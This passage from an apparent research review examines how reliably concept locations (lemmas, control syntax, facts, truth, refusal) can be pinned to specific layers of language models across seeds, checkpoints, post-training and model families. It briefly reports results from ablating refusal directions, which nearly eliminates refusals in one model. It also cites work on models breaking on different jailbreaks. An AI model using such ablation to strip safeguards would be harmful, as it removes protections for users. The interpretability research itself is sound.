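In newer models, word identity becomes harder to decode from deeper layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, using text in six languages. They trained some probes to identify a word's lemma, its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and others to identify its inflection, such as past tense or plural.

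Linear probes identified lemmas best in layers 0 to 2, where their accuracy was usually between 0.8 and 1.0. In later layers, the size of the decline varied widely between models. Accuracy fell from 0.9 to 0.3 in DeBERTa-v3-large but stayed relatively high in the deeper layers of Pythia-6.9B. The accuracy of nonlinear probes declined less, so the later layers still contained some lemma information that linear probes couldn't extract.

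Probe accuracy for inflection stayed between 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer, with Turkish slightly lower at 0.85 to 0.92. Nonlinear probes did no better. Accuracy this uniform across layers can't support a claim that inflection belongs to any particular layer.

The pattern held for old and new models, which makes it one of the more widely replicated results about layers. The early position of lemmas is unsurprising, since the input vectors already identify the words. But grammar of this simple kind is also readable from the start, and it stays readable in later layers.

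Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, give indirect evidence on the step from surface features to syntax. They took many short texts and estimated, for each one, the number of independent directions in which the activations of similar texts vary. They then predicted this number from 46 properties of the text, including its length, word frequencies and clause structure. They did this at an early, a middle and a late layer of Pythia-6.9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Apertus-8B.

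In all three models, the properties explained the most variation at the middle layer (44% to 55%, compared with 25% to 27% at the early layer). Removing four surface properties, such as word count and average word length, cut the explained variation by 16% to 24% at the early layer but by only 4% to 6% at the middle layer. Properties such as subject dependencies and verb structure became more prominent at the middle and late layers.

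These results fit a loose order from surface features to syntax in three current model families. They concern the shape of the activations rather than what a probe can read from them, and they cover only three layers per model, which is too few to locate a peak. Neither Domenichelli and colleagues nor Li and Subramani tested semantic roles or coreference, so their results don't show whether the upper part of the 2019 pipeline holds.

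### An understood subject in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

A harder syntactic test shows how uncertain a peak can be in a modern model. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who will leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John is. Linguists call this relation control, which is unrelated to control tasks. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, wrote 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German, half with verbs like "told" and half with verbs like "promised". They trained linear probes to identify the understood subject at every layer of seven models, using five combinations of token vectors as input.

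They trained each probe from three random seeds. The language model and the sentences stayed the same, so any differences between seeds come only from training the probe. For each model, the table gives the three accuracies at the layer and token combination with the highest average.

| Model | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.833 | 0.812 | 0.896 |
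| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 0.812 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 0.604 | 0.479 | 0.625 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 0.646 | 0.604 | 0.729 |

In the Gemma-4 base model, accuracy ranged from 0.479 to 0.625 across seeds, or from 23 to 30 correct sentences out of 48. The second run was slightly worse than guessing, but a reader who saw only the third might conclude that the model weakly represents the relation. In the larger Qwen model, the number of correct sentences varied by one across seeds.

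Seeds can matter this much because each probe had only 47 training sentences but at least a thousand weights. Many different weightings fit so few sentences perfectly, and the random start affects which one the training reaches. Most of these weightings also work on the sentence left out if the signal is strong, but their predictions differ if it is weak. More training sentences would reduce the problem, as would a penalty on large weights, which Lu and colleagues did not use.

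The seed can change the location of the peak as well as its height. In the Gemma-4 Instruct model, the first seed scored 0.646 at the shared location but 0.667 at its own peak, which therefore came from a different layer or different tokens.

Even averaged over seeds, the Gemma base model's scores don't show a signal, so naming a peak layer for it would mean little. On 48 sentences, the score of a probe performing at chance has a standard error of about 0.07, and the best of 100 independent probes of this kind would score about 0.68 on average. Correlated errors would lower that figure, but none of the base model's three scores in the table is above 0.625.

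Most of the higher scores have another weakness. The verb alone determines the answer, so a probe can succeed by learning that "promise" points to the first noun. Lu and colleagues tested this by leaving all sentences with a given verb out of the training data. The probes passed on the "told" sentences in every model but failed on the "promised" sentences in the six smaller models, including three whose probes had scored at least 0.90 on the ordinary test. Those peaks may only mark the layer where the verb is easiest to recognise.

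Qwen3-14B passed on both kinds of sentence. For the "promised" sentences, accuracy stayed above 0.9 on both the ordinary test and the new-verb test from layer 12 to layer 25 of 40. Accuracy peaked at layer 17 with one combination of tokens and at layer 22 with another. With so few sentences, readers can rely on the plateau but not on the exact peak.

The models did not necessarily use the understood subject, even when a probe could read it. Qwen3-14B chose the better paraphrase of a "promised" sentence 58% of the time, although a probe could read the answer perfectly. In the smaller Instruct model, adding a vector along the probe's direction had no effect on the model's answers.

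Lu and colleagues also patched activations between sentences in four of the models. Patching worked best within about two layers of the probe's peak in the two base models, but ten layers after it in the two Instruct models (layer 26 instead of 16, and layer 27 instead of 17). The ten-layer gap is only approximate for Qwen3-14B, because the patching effect was between 0.14 and 0.19 from layer 22 to layer 27. That model had also answered only 5 of the 24 "promised" questions wrongly before patching, which left few errors to correct.

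## Other training runs, checkpoints and post-training

Nearly every layer number in the previous sections comes from a single training run. Using new test sentences or retraining the probe can show whether a peak is stable in that one network, but not whether training the model again with the same setup would put the peak in the same layer. The few studies that have checked found that the timing of learning and the broad arrangement of the layers repeat well from run to run, but the layer that contains a particular component can change.

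### Why another run could use another layer

Many different sets of weights predict text about equally well, and the pretraining seed (the starting weights, the data order or both) partly determines which set training reaches.

Some of these sets differ only in labelling. A layer adds up the outputs of its attention heads, so exchanging two heads within the layer, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Layers can't be exchanged this way, because each one works on what the earlier ones have written. But the residual stream still leaves a lot of freedom in where a signal is written. If layer 3 writes a signal that no layer uses until layer 9, a network in which layer 5 writes it could work equally well.

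Deeper models have more ways to arrange the same computation across layers. Suppose a computation takes two steps, and the second has to happen in a later layer than the first. A two-layer model has one way to arrange them, a six-layer model has 15, and a 32-layer model has 496. These arrangements won't be equally likely, since each step also has to fit in with everything else the network does. The count shows that a step could end up in different layers in different training runs, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

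Neither a retrained probe nor a confidence set for the peak layer can reveal such trades, because both concern a single network.

### Models trained more than once

Repeating a pretraining run is expensive. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced a suite of language models with public checkpoints, but only one run of each model. Its developers estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million in computing, and pointed readers interested in seeds to other collections, such as MultiBERTs, which contains BERT models trained with different seeds.

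Two years later, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs to the suite, making ten at each of five sizes. A third collection, DataDecide, covers more kinds of data with fewer repeat runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having 25 training-data recipes, with three one-billion-parameter models for each. The three models train on 100 billion tokens each and differ only in a seed that sets both the starting weights and the data order.

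These collections have produced few results about layers. *PolyPythias* examined task performance, internal representations and the course of training, and concluded that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Even when all of these are stable, a concept's location can still shift by a few layers between seeds. MultiBERTs would be well suited to checking how much of the seven-layer spread in syntax peaks, described in the previous section, comes from the seed alone.

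Chang and colleagues applied the standard selection filters for refusal to twelve models, which came from three pretraining runs, each post-trained with four seeds. No combination of layer and token position passed the filters in all twelve models, and the most any combination passed in was five.

### Word ambiguity in nine small models

The most detailed evidence about individual layers comes from Pythia-14M, a model with six layers of four attention heads each. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how it handles ambiguous nouns such as "lamb", which means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". People had rated how related the noun's meanings were in 504 pairs of sentences, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each layer, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the noun's vectors in the two sentences and calculated R², the share of the variation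 in the ratings that this distance explains.

They also recorded how much attention each head directed from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. In the main release of the model, R² was highest at layer 3, which also contained the head that attended most to that word. This head put 0.76 of its attention there, about 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. Disabling it and another head in layer 3 reduced performance more than disabling two other heads in that layer.

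They then repeated the scan, but not the ablations, at all 154 checkpoints of nine more training runs. Learning followed a very similar course in every run, with R² changing sharply at about the same checkpoints and attention to the deciding word changing most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in roughly half of the runs and in layer 4 in the others, so a paper based on one run could have confidently reported either layer. If the split was five to four, two runs picked at random would agree on the layer only 44% of the time.

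A shift of one layer is small, but it is a sixth of the depth of a six-layer model. It is unknown whether the equivalent shift in a 32-layer model would be one layer or five. The variation was also limited, since the head appeared only in one of the two middle layers.

The mechanism that moved may be more general than sense disambiguation. In the original sentences, the word that determines the noun's meaning comes directly before it. When Rivière and Trott changed them to the pattern "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head in the main model attended to "of", so it mostly attends to the previous word. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, had tracked such heads in layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-14M and likewise found that they form at similar checkpoints regardless of the seed.

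Pythia-14M is also a weak model, with an R² of 0.15 compared with 0.52 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia and 0.64 for agreement between people. Locations may be more consistent in larger models, or less consistent because more locations would work equally well. Disabling six of the best candidates among the larger Pythia's 384 heads had very little effect, which suggests that other heads do some of the same work.

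### Patterns that do repeat

When researchers compare whole networks instead of single heads, the runs look much more alike. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, used a similarity measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If Xᵢ and Xⱼ hold the activations of two layers for the same texts, with each column's average subtracted, then

CKA(i, j) = ‖XᵢᵀXⱼ‖² / (‖XᵢᵀXᵢ‖ × ‖XⱼᵀXⱼ‖)

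The similarity score for two layers is 1 if they arrange the texts in the same way, up to a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if their arrangements are unrelated. A 14-layer model has 91 pairs of layers, so 91 scores describe how similar its layers are to each other. Cheng and colleagues trained such a model from three seeds, for 10 billion tokens each. On average, the scores from two seeds correlated at 0.996 and differed by 0.014. They also report correlations above 0.99 for three other training methods, but those models seem to start from layers already trained on symbolic data, so only the first result tests training from scratch.

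The correlation of 0.996 is weaker evidence for fixed locations than it seems. Neighbouring layers resemble each other more than distant ones in any transformer, and this alone will make the 91 values from two networks correlate. CKA depends mainly on the directions in which activations vary most, so a single head could move from layer 3 to layer 4 with hardly any effect on it. Cheng and colleagues also compared the seeds after training them for a tenth as long as their main run, when layers are less distinct than they later become.

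Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found a similar overall organisation in four runs of a three-million-parameter model, each with different starting weights and data order. They mapped how each attention head affects the prediction of different kinds of token, and the maps developed in much the same way in all four runs. But the model has only two layers, and one of its best-known mechanisms, which continues a repeated phrase, needs both. A head in the first layer looks one token back, and a head in the second uses the result. Neither step could happen in a different layer, so these runs can't show whether layers trade roles.

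None of this conflicts with the result from Pythia-14M, because two networks can process text in the same broad stages and still perform a given step in different neighbouring layers. The evidence supports expecting a concept in the same region of the network after a new training run, but not at the same layer number.

### Does the peak settle during pretraining?

If a peak layer keeps moving during training, its location in the final model depends on when the developers stopped training. The word-ambiguity study offers some evidence against such movement. Rivière and Trott plotted each model's learning curve twice, first with the layer that was best at the end of training and then with whichever layer was best at each checkpoint. For Pythia-14M, the two curves correlated at 0.96 over 154 checkpoints. For five of the larger models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correlation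 over 20 checkpoints rounded to 1.00.

A high correlation between the curves doesn't show that the best layer stayed the same, because two layers that improve together produce similar curves even if one overtakes the other. In Pythia-14M, performance at layer 3 dipped between steps 5,000 and 50,000, but the dip was smaller when Rivière and Trott used the best layer at each checkpoint, so another layer must have outperformed layer 3 for part of that time. In the larger models, the near-perfect correlation makes such changes less likely, at least at the checkpoints they sampled.

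A function can also shift between components within a layer during training. In Pythia-14M, disabling one head in layer 3 did more harm early in training, while disabling its neighbour did more harm later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton". A layer-by-layer scan would miss this shift, but it would have shown a moving peak if the second head had been in layer 4.

A peak measured very early in training probably means little. Cheng and colleagues found that nearly all layers of their models resembled one another at the first checkpoint they examined and separated into distinct groups only as training went on. When layers are that similar, their scores are likely to form a plateau. This fits the earlier result for OLMo 7B, in which neighbouring layers began to cancel each other's output only some way into training.

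Rubin and colleagues followed a concept through OLMo 3's training without testing whether its location changed. They probed layer 24 at every stage, and accuracy rose only from 98.3% early in pretraining to 99.1% in the released base model. Results from one fixed layer can't show whether the peak moved, and with accuracy this close to the maximum, a scan of all the layers might not have shown it either. They chose layer 60 for the untrained model, but that choice came from a test with a weaker added vector, so it doesn't show that the concept moved from late layers to early ones.

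Work on Pythia suggests that the useful layers for one linguistic task settle early. By step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, Pythia-14M had nearly reached its final performance. Larger models continued to improve well after that. Testing the locations of their useful layers directly would mean scanning every layer at every checkpoint and publishing a confidence set for each checkpoint.

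### Where facts are located after post-training

Post-training starts from a finished network, so it has much less room to rearrange the layers. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with SFT models, whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and with Instruct models, which had gone through every stage of post-training.

To locate facts, they used a version of causal tracing with a second statement in place of noise. A pair might consist of the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" and the false one "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the residual stream at one token and one layer from the true statement into the false one, and measured

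M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

They repeated this for every token and layer, and averaged the results over up to 487 pairs to make a map. In the Llama-3.1-8B family, the base and Instruct maps correlated at 0.981 to 0.998 across seven datasets, and the base and SFT maps at 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral-7B gave similar results except on negated translations, where the base and SFT maps correlated at −0.08. A location map is uninformative if the model can't do the task, and this SFT model tended to answer "TRUE" even to false statements, so almost any patch appeared to work.

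Du and colleagues conclude that post-training has little influence on where models store knowledge. But several features of their method raise the correlation between maps. Before comparing two maps, they divided each map's range into 20 equal steps and set everything in the lower half to zero, which removed differences between weak sites. Token position also determines part of each map in advance. The two statements are identical up to the city's name, so patching an earlier token has no effect in any model. Patching the last token after the final layer copies the answer itself, so it works in every model.

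An invented map shows how much movement such a correlation can hide. It has 32 layers and 12 tokens, ten of which score zero at every layer. The subject token's score is 1.0 up to layer 10, then falls by 0.1 per layer to zero at layer 20. The last token's score is zero up to layer 13, then rises by 0.1 per layer to 1.0 at layer 23. In a second model, both changes happen at earlier layers.

| How much earlier | Correlation between the two maps |
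|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.996 |
| 2 layers | 0.984 |
| 3 layers | 0.965 |

A map that used only each token's average, repeated at every layer, would have a correlation of 0.68 with the first map. If the real maps change as gradually as the first map, correlations of 0.98 and above are good evidence against a shift of three layers or more, but compatible with a shift of one or two. Individual cells in the Llama maps differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, though Du and colleagues don't relate these differences to a shift in depth. Comparing each token's curve across layers separately, without the cut-off, would be a stricter test.

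The location can also stay the same while the representation changes. When Du and colleagues copied activations from a base model into its post-trained version, the patch nearly always worked, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They infer that post-trained models keep the old representations of facts and also develop new ones.

### Truth and refusal after post-training

In the Llama family, the truth directions from the base, SFT and Instruct models were very similar. On the Instruct model's activations, a probe trained on the base model was on average as accurate as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points over six datasets. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction also worked about as well as using its own. But Du and colleagues computed the direction at layer 12 in all three models, so the comparison doesn't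 test whether the best layer moved. The variance ratios described earlier suggest that it moves by one layer at most.

For refusal, Du and colleagues selected a layer separately for each model, using the filtered search described earlier. Position −1 is the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 11, position −4 | Layer 11, position −2 | Layer 11, position −1 |
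| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | Layer 13, position −1 | not tested | Layer 13, position −1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Layer 23, position −1 | not tested | Layer 23, position −1 |

The layer is the same within all three families, which would be very unlikely if the searches had picked layers at random. The change in token position in Llama is harder to interpret because the base model uses a different prompt format from the others. Counting back four tokens in one format and one token in another leads to different text, so the position might have changed even if the model had not.

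The direction at that layer did change. The Llama Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. In Gemma, the corresponding rates were 0% and 87%. Du and colleagues report that the base direction fails in Qwen as well, but their figures there are more mixed. Removing it lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% from removing the model's own direction, but adding it to harmless requests produced far fewer refusals than adding the model's own direction did. After post-training, an engineer may be able to reuse the layer number but still need to compute a new direction at that layer.

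The agreement on layer 11 also depends on a weak measurement. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and removing its own direction lowered this to 17%. Adding the direction had a larger effect, raising refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%.

### When the best steering layer moves

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found much less stability for a different concept, the use of analogies. It tried steering models towards analogies at each layer and kept the layer with the best combined score on 100 prompts. It also calculated a "stability transition", the depth at which the direction stops changing much from one layer to the next.

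| Model | Best layer, base → Instruct | Transition, base → Instruct | Best score, base → Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 → 9 | 18 → 20 | 1.38 → 3.52 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 → 18 | 26 → 28 | 1.36 → 3.90 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0 → 16 | 25 → 24 | 1.88 → 3.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 → 11 | 18 → 19 | 2.35 → 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 18 → 18 | 24 → 24 | 2.57 → 3.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 29 → 24 | 32 → 32 | 3.05 → 3.14 |
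| Qwen-2.5-32B | 45 → 25 | 48 → 46 | 2.67 → 3.20 |

The best layer for steering was the same before and after post-training in only one of seven model pairs. The three Gemma pairs are weak evidence that the layer moved, because steering worked badly at the base models' best layers, and the highest of many low scores may be due to chance. In the four Llama and Qwen pairs, steering worked reasonably well in both models. The best layer stayed the same in one of these pairs and moved towards the input by 4, 5 and 20 layers in the other three.

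The transition moved by no more than two layers in any pair, so the direction forms at about the same depth before and after post-training, although the best layer for intervening can change a good deal. The paper reports that the best layers lie near the transition, but in the Instruct version of Qwen-2.5-32B, the best layer is 21 layers away from it. That best layer is also 20 layers from the base version's, but without the scores of the other layers, a reader can't tell whether post-training moved it or whether both versions have a long run of layers with nearly equal scores, where the top layer is a matter of chance.

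### A design that separates the sources of variation

Most of these studies change one thing at a time, so their results don't show which change matters most. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to measuring the changes on a common scale, but it compares attention to individual tokens, not layers. Agreement was 0.968 between base and instruct versions of a model and 0.821 between Pythia models that differ only in seed. According to the paper, the seed comparison used longer texts. That may have lowered the seed figure considerably, because models of different sizes, which also start from different weights, agreed at 0.889.

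The choice of data also adds variation. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeated its layer selection on twenty splits of the same topics, each with ten topics for choosing the layer and fifteen for evaluation. For English in one model, the main split gave an agreement score of 0.473, the lowest of the twenty, while the median was 0.717. Using a single split could have badly misrepresented the method, although the ranking of the three languages never changed.

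To compare these sources, a researcher can treat the location found in a scan as a sum:

location = overall average + run + checkpoint + dataset + remainder

Each term after the average has its own variance, and the remainder includes sampling error and any combined effects, such as a dataset that peaks late only in certain runs. A suitable study could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one concept, one kind of scan and one token position, and keep them fixed.
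2. Take the ten runs of one model size in PolyPythias, at the same four checkpoints.
3. Collect five datasets for the concept from different sources, and split each into two halves with no shared templates.
4. Scan every combination, which makes 10 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 400 scans and requires no new pretraining.
5. Estimate the sampling error from the differences between halves, then use an analysis of variance to separate the other terms.

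The peak layer is a poor measure for step 5 because a few test items can move it across a plateau. The lead of one layer over another, with both named in advance, is steadier. In Pythia-14M, for example, layer 3's lead over layer 4 in attention to the deciding word would be positive in about half of the runs and negative in the rest, while its average could be close to zero. Researchers should therefore publish the value for each run as well as the variances.

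The variances also show how to spend a limited budget. Suppose, in squared layers, that runs have a variance of 1, datasets 4 and the remainder 1, all at one checkpoint. The variance of an average over several runs and datasets is

1 / runs + 4 / datasets + 1 / (runs × datasets)

| Scans | Standard error of the average location |
|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 dataset | 2.4 layers |
| 10 runs, 1 dataset | 2.0 layers |
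| 1 run, 10 datasets | 1.2 layers |
| 2 runs, 5 datasets | 1.2 layers |

With these invented figures, scanning ten runs on one dataset is hardly better than a single scan. Scanning one run on ten datasets is much better, but the researcher would underestimate the error. Those scans differ only in their dataset and remainder, so their spread suggests a standard error of √(5/10), or about 0.7 layers, which leaves out the variance between runs. The researcher could not detect that variance from scans of a single run.

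Estimating the variance in a concept's location between training runs takes more runs than most studies have. If locations follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval from three runs extends from about 0.3 to 40 times the estimated variance. With ten runs, it extends from about 0.5 to 3.3 times the estimate. DataDecide has only three runs per recipe, but pooling all 25 recipes would narrow the interval to between 0.7 and 1.5 times the estimate, if the variance is the same for every recipe.

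A further step would be to separate the effects of the two things the seed sets, the starting weights and the order of the training data. Chang and colleagues trained extra models that share only their starting weights or only their data order with an existing run, and others that repeat its seed exactly on different hardware. Even the exact repeats can diverge, because calculations on graphics processors aren't fully reproducible. Layer scans of these models would show whether a concept's location depends on the random starting weights or on the data order.

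## Comparing layers across model families and sizes

Models from different families or of different sizes can have different numbers of layers, so a reader who learns that a concept peaks at layer 14 of a 32-layer model still has to decide where to look in an 80-layer one. The common rules for matching layers give very different answers, and the evidence for matching regions of two networks is much stronger than the evidence for matching single layers.

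### Three ways to match a layer

The simplest rule keeps the number and goes to layer 14. It would be right if all models took the same steps in the same order and deeper ones only added more at the end. Relative depth assumes instead that a deeper model stretches the whole computation evenly:

layer in model B = layer in model A × (layers in B / layers in A) = 14 × 80/32 = 35

Even if this were exactly true, the match would be coarse, because each layer of the smaller model corresponds to 2.5 layers of the larger one.

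Researchers can also match layers by how similar their activations are, rather than by layer number. Vectors from two models usually differ in dimension and never share axes, so Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared which texts had similar activations within each model. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models from five developers and found each text's ten nearest neighbours at every layer. They measured the similarity of two layers as the average share of neighbours in common, which would be about 0.5% for unrelated layers. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten neighbours, while layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model shared none.

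The table gives invented scores for layer 14 of a 32-layer model against five layers of an 80-layer one.

| Layer of the larger model | 14 | 20 | 26 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neighbours | 34% | 39% | **41%** | 38% | 22% |

Matching by layer number would give layer 14, matching by similarity would give layer 26, and matching by relative depth would give layer 35. The similarity scores for layers 20 to 35 are so close that another set of texts might change the best match.

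In the real comparisons, the most similar layers were at roughly the same relative depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports the same pattern using a different method, fitting linear maps between the activations of models with different numbers of layers. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model spread the same kind of computation over more layers.

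Layers in models of different depths don't correspond at a constant ratio. When Wolfram and Schein compared the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B with the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the early layers matched almost one to one, while many middle layers of Llama corresponded to a few in Mistral. They suggest that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one, perhaps because a model of any size has to parse its input. But layer 15 is at a relative depth of 0.47 in Mistral and 0.19 in Llama, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that matching layers are always at similar relative depths.

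Their significance test is good evidence that models go through similar stages in a similar order, but it doesn't show which layer matches which. It compares pairs of layers inside a diagonal band with pairs outside it, and similarity was higher inside the band for every pair of models (the largest p-value was 0.005). The band is wider for models that differ more in depth. For models with 32 and 80 layers, it pairs layer 14 of the smaller model with layers 14 to 62 of the larger one, so it includes both the match by layer number and the match by relative depth.

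How closely layers match also depends on the texts used to compare them. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations at all depths on web text, but their late layers were much less similar on prompts that test instruction following. Two layers can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the concept a researcher cares about. In the ice-climbing example, many of the shared neighbours were texts that ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter.

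Published peaks for specific concepts allow a more direct test of relative depth. The variance ratio for truth peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B and at layer 33 in the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the layer 30 that relative depth predicts. For refusal, layer 14 of Llama-2 7B corresponds by relative depth to layer 35 of the 70B model, but the search described earlier chose layer 21. In Qwen, the predicted layer for refusal is about 20 layers too early.

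### Taking the best match over all pairs

Researchers who don't know which layers of two models should match often score every pair and report the highest score. For models with 32 and 80 layers, that means 2,560 pairs. If the models were unrelated and the scores independent, the highest score would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.6 for two 12-layer models. Correlation between layers reduces this effect, but deeper models will still tend to look more alike because they have more pairs.

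*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes a second source of inflation. For unrelated data, CKA rises with the number of dimensions in the activation vectors relative to the number of test items, and larger models usually have more dimensions as well as more layers. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level, k/(n − 1), depends only on the number of neighbours k and the number of items n.

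Their correction extends the maximum-statistic test to pairs of layers. If t is the 95th percentile of the maxima after shuffling the items in one model, then

corrected score = (highest real score − t) / (1 − t)

and anything below t counts as zero. With t at 0.25, a highest score of 0.40 becomes 0.20. In simulations of unrelated models, the raw maximum rose as the number of layers went from 2 to 128, while the corrected score stayed stable. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation.

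Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to a test of the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, even when one handles text and another images. They compared 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. The correlation between the highest CKA score and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that better models agree more on which items are close to each other, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement.

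A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero. The correction covers vector length and depth together, so the drop doesn't show how much came from searching over layers. The result does favour the measure that Wolfram and Schein chose. Their test also avoids the inflation, because it compares averages over many pairs of layers instead of the single best pair.

### Separation curves with several peaks

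Overall similarity can't show whether a particular concept appears at the same depth in different families. Henry, an independent researcher, made that comparison in the study of 35 models mentioned earlier, which covers eight families and sizes from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The seven concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. For each concept, a language model wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts. The separation at layer l is

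S(l) = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖ / √(½(V_A + V_B))

where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the two classes, and V_A and V_B are the total variances within them. If the classes are the same size, S(l) is twice the square root of the variance ratio used for truth, so the two measures always peak at the same layer.

Plotting S(l) against depth gives the separation curve. Henry cuts the curve at the low points between peaks and calls each piece a concept allocation zone. On average, a concept had 2.20 zones per model. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, for instance, the curve for temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12.

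One explanation is that a model represents the same concept in more than one way. The directions that separated the classes at a shallow peak and at a deep peak were only loosely related, with average cosine similarities of 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Henry had predicted that shallow peaks would reflect telltale words and that deep peaks would reflect meaning in context. The test didn't support this, since the directions at both kinds of peak were nearly unrelated to the vectors of concept-related words.

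Some dips may have nothing to do with the concept. Like the variance ratio, S(l) includes spread in unrelated directions, so a few dimensions with very large values can lower it. The number of peaks also depends on how far a bump must stand out to count as one. In GPT-2 XL, the seven concepts had seven zones in total when this threshold was 10% of the curve's maximum and ten when it was 0.5%.

### An order that depended on the definition of the peak

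If a curve has several peaks, any claim about where its concept comes in the network needs a rule for choosing the main one. Henry's study shows how much can depend on that rule. It asked whether concepts peak in the same order in different models, even if their exact depths differ, and measured agreement with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

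Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so if 15 pairs are in the same order in both rankings and 6 are reversed, tau is (15 − 6)/21, or 0.43. Henry compared each model's ranking with the average ranking across models.

| Analysis | Main peak | Median tau | Models with positive tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 7 concepts | Rule not fully recoverable | 0.473 | 26 of 26 |
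| Recomputation, 7 concepts | Zone with the highest combined score | 0.05 | 17 of 29 |
| Same data as the recomputation | Tallest peak | 0.43 | not reported |
| Related analysis, 17 concepts | Tallest peak | 0.404 | 27 of 28 |

The first version, from May 2026, reported a consistent order. In August, Henry withdrew that claim after recomputing the order with a combined score. The score is higher for peaks that stand out, lie in wide zones and occur where the activations vary mainly along one direction. With this score, the median tau was 0.05, which corresponds to 11 of 21 pairs in the same order, and the p-value was 0.54. When Henry instead used the tallest peak in the same curves, the median tau was 0.43.

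The choice matters because the leading zones can be nearly tied. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, negation has zones peaking at layers 13 and 19 with combined scores of 0.44 and 0.41, so a small change in the data could move its location from 27% to 40% of the network's depth. Credibility's main peak in the same model made a larger jump, from layer 29 to layer 45, after Henry rebuilt the set of texts.

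Henry treats the combined score as primary because it was the study's final definition, but also discloses the more favourable result. That is sound reporting, but it doesn't make the combined score the better measure of order. Researchers who name a "best layer" normally mean the tallest peak, and the data suggest a moderate common order for those layers. The 0.43 has no published p-value, and it isn't clear whether each model's own depths count towards the average order. If they do, even 29 unrelated orders would have an average tau of about 0.12.

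The 17-concept analysis supports the same conclusion, but it comes from the same researcher and uses some of the same models and concepts, so it is not an independent replication. A tau of 0.404 means that about 70% of concept pairs were in the same order. The concepts' average depths ranged from 21% to 81%, and much of the agreement may come from pairs near opposite ends of that range. For concepts closer together, the choice of texts may determine the order. When Henry repeated the measurement on four models with texts from 14 language models instead of one, the typical peak moved by 9.4% of the network's depth, which is three layers in a 32-layer model and seven or eight in an 80-layer one.

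### Where the depth of an ablation matters

Model families also seem to differ in how much the layer matters. Henry removed each concept's direction at different layers and measured how much separation remained at the end of the network. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the direction persisted through the later layers, and removing it worked about equally well at any of them. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma.

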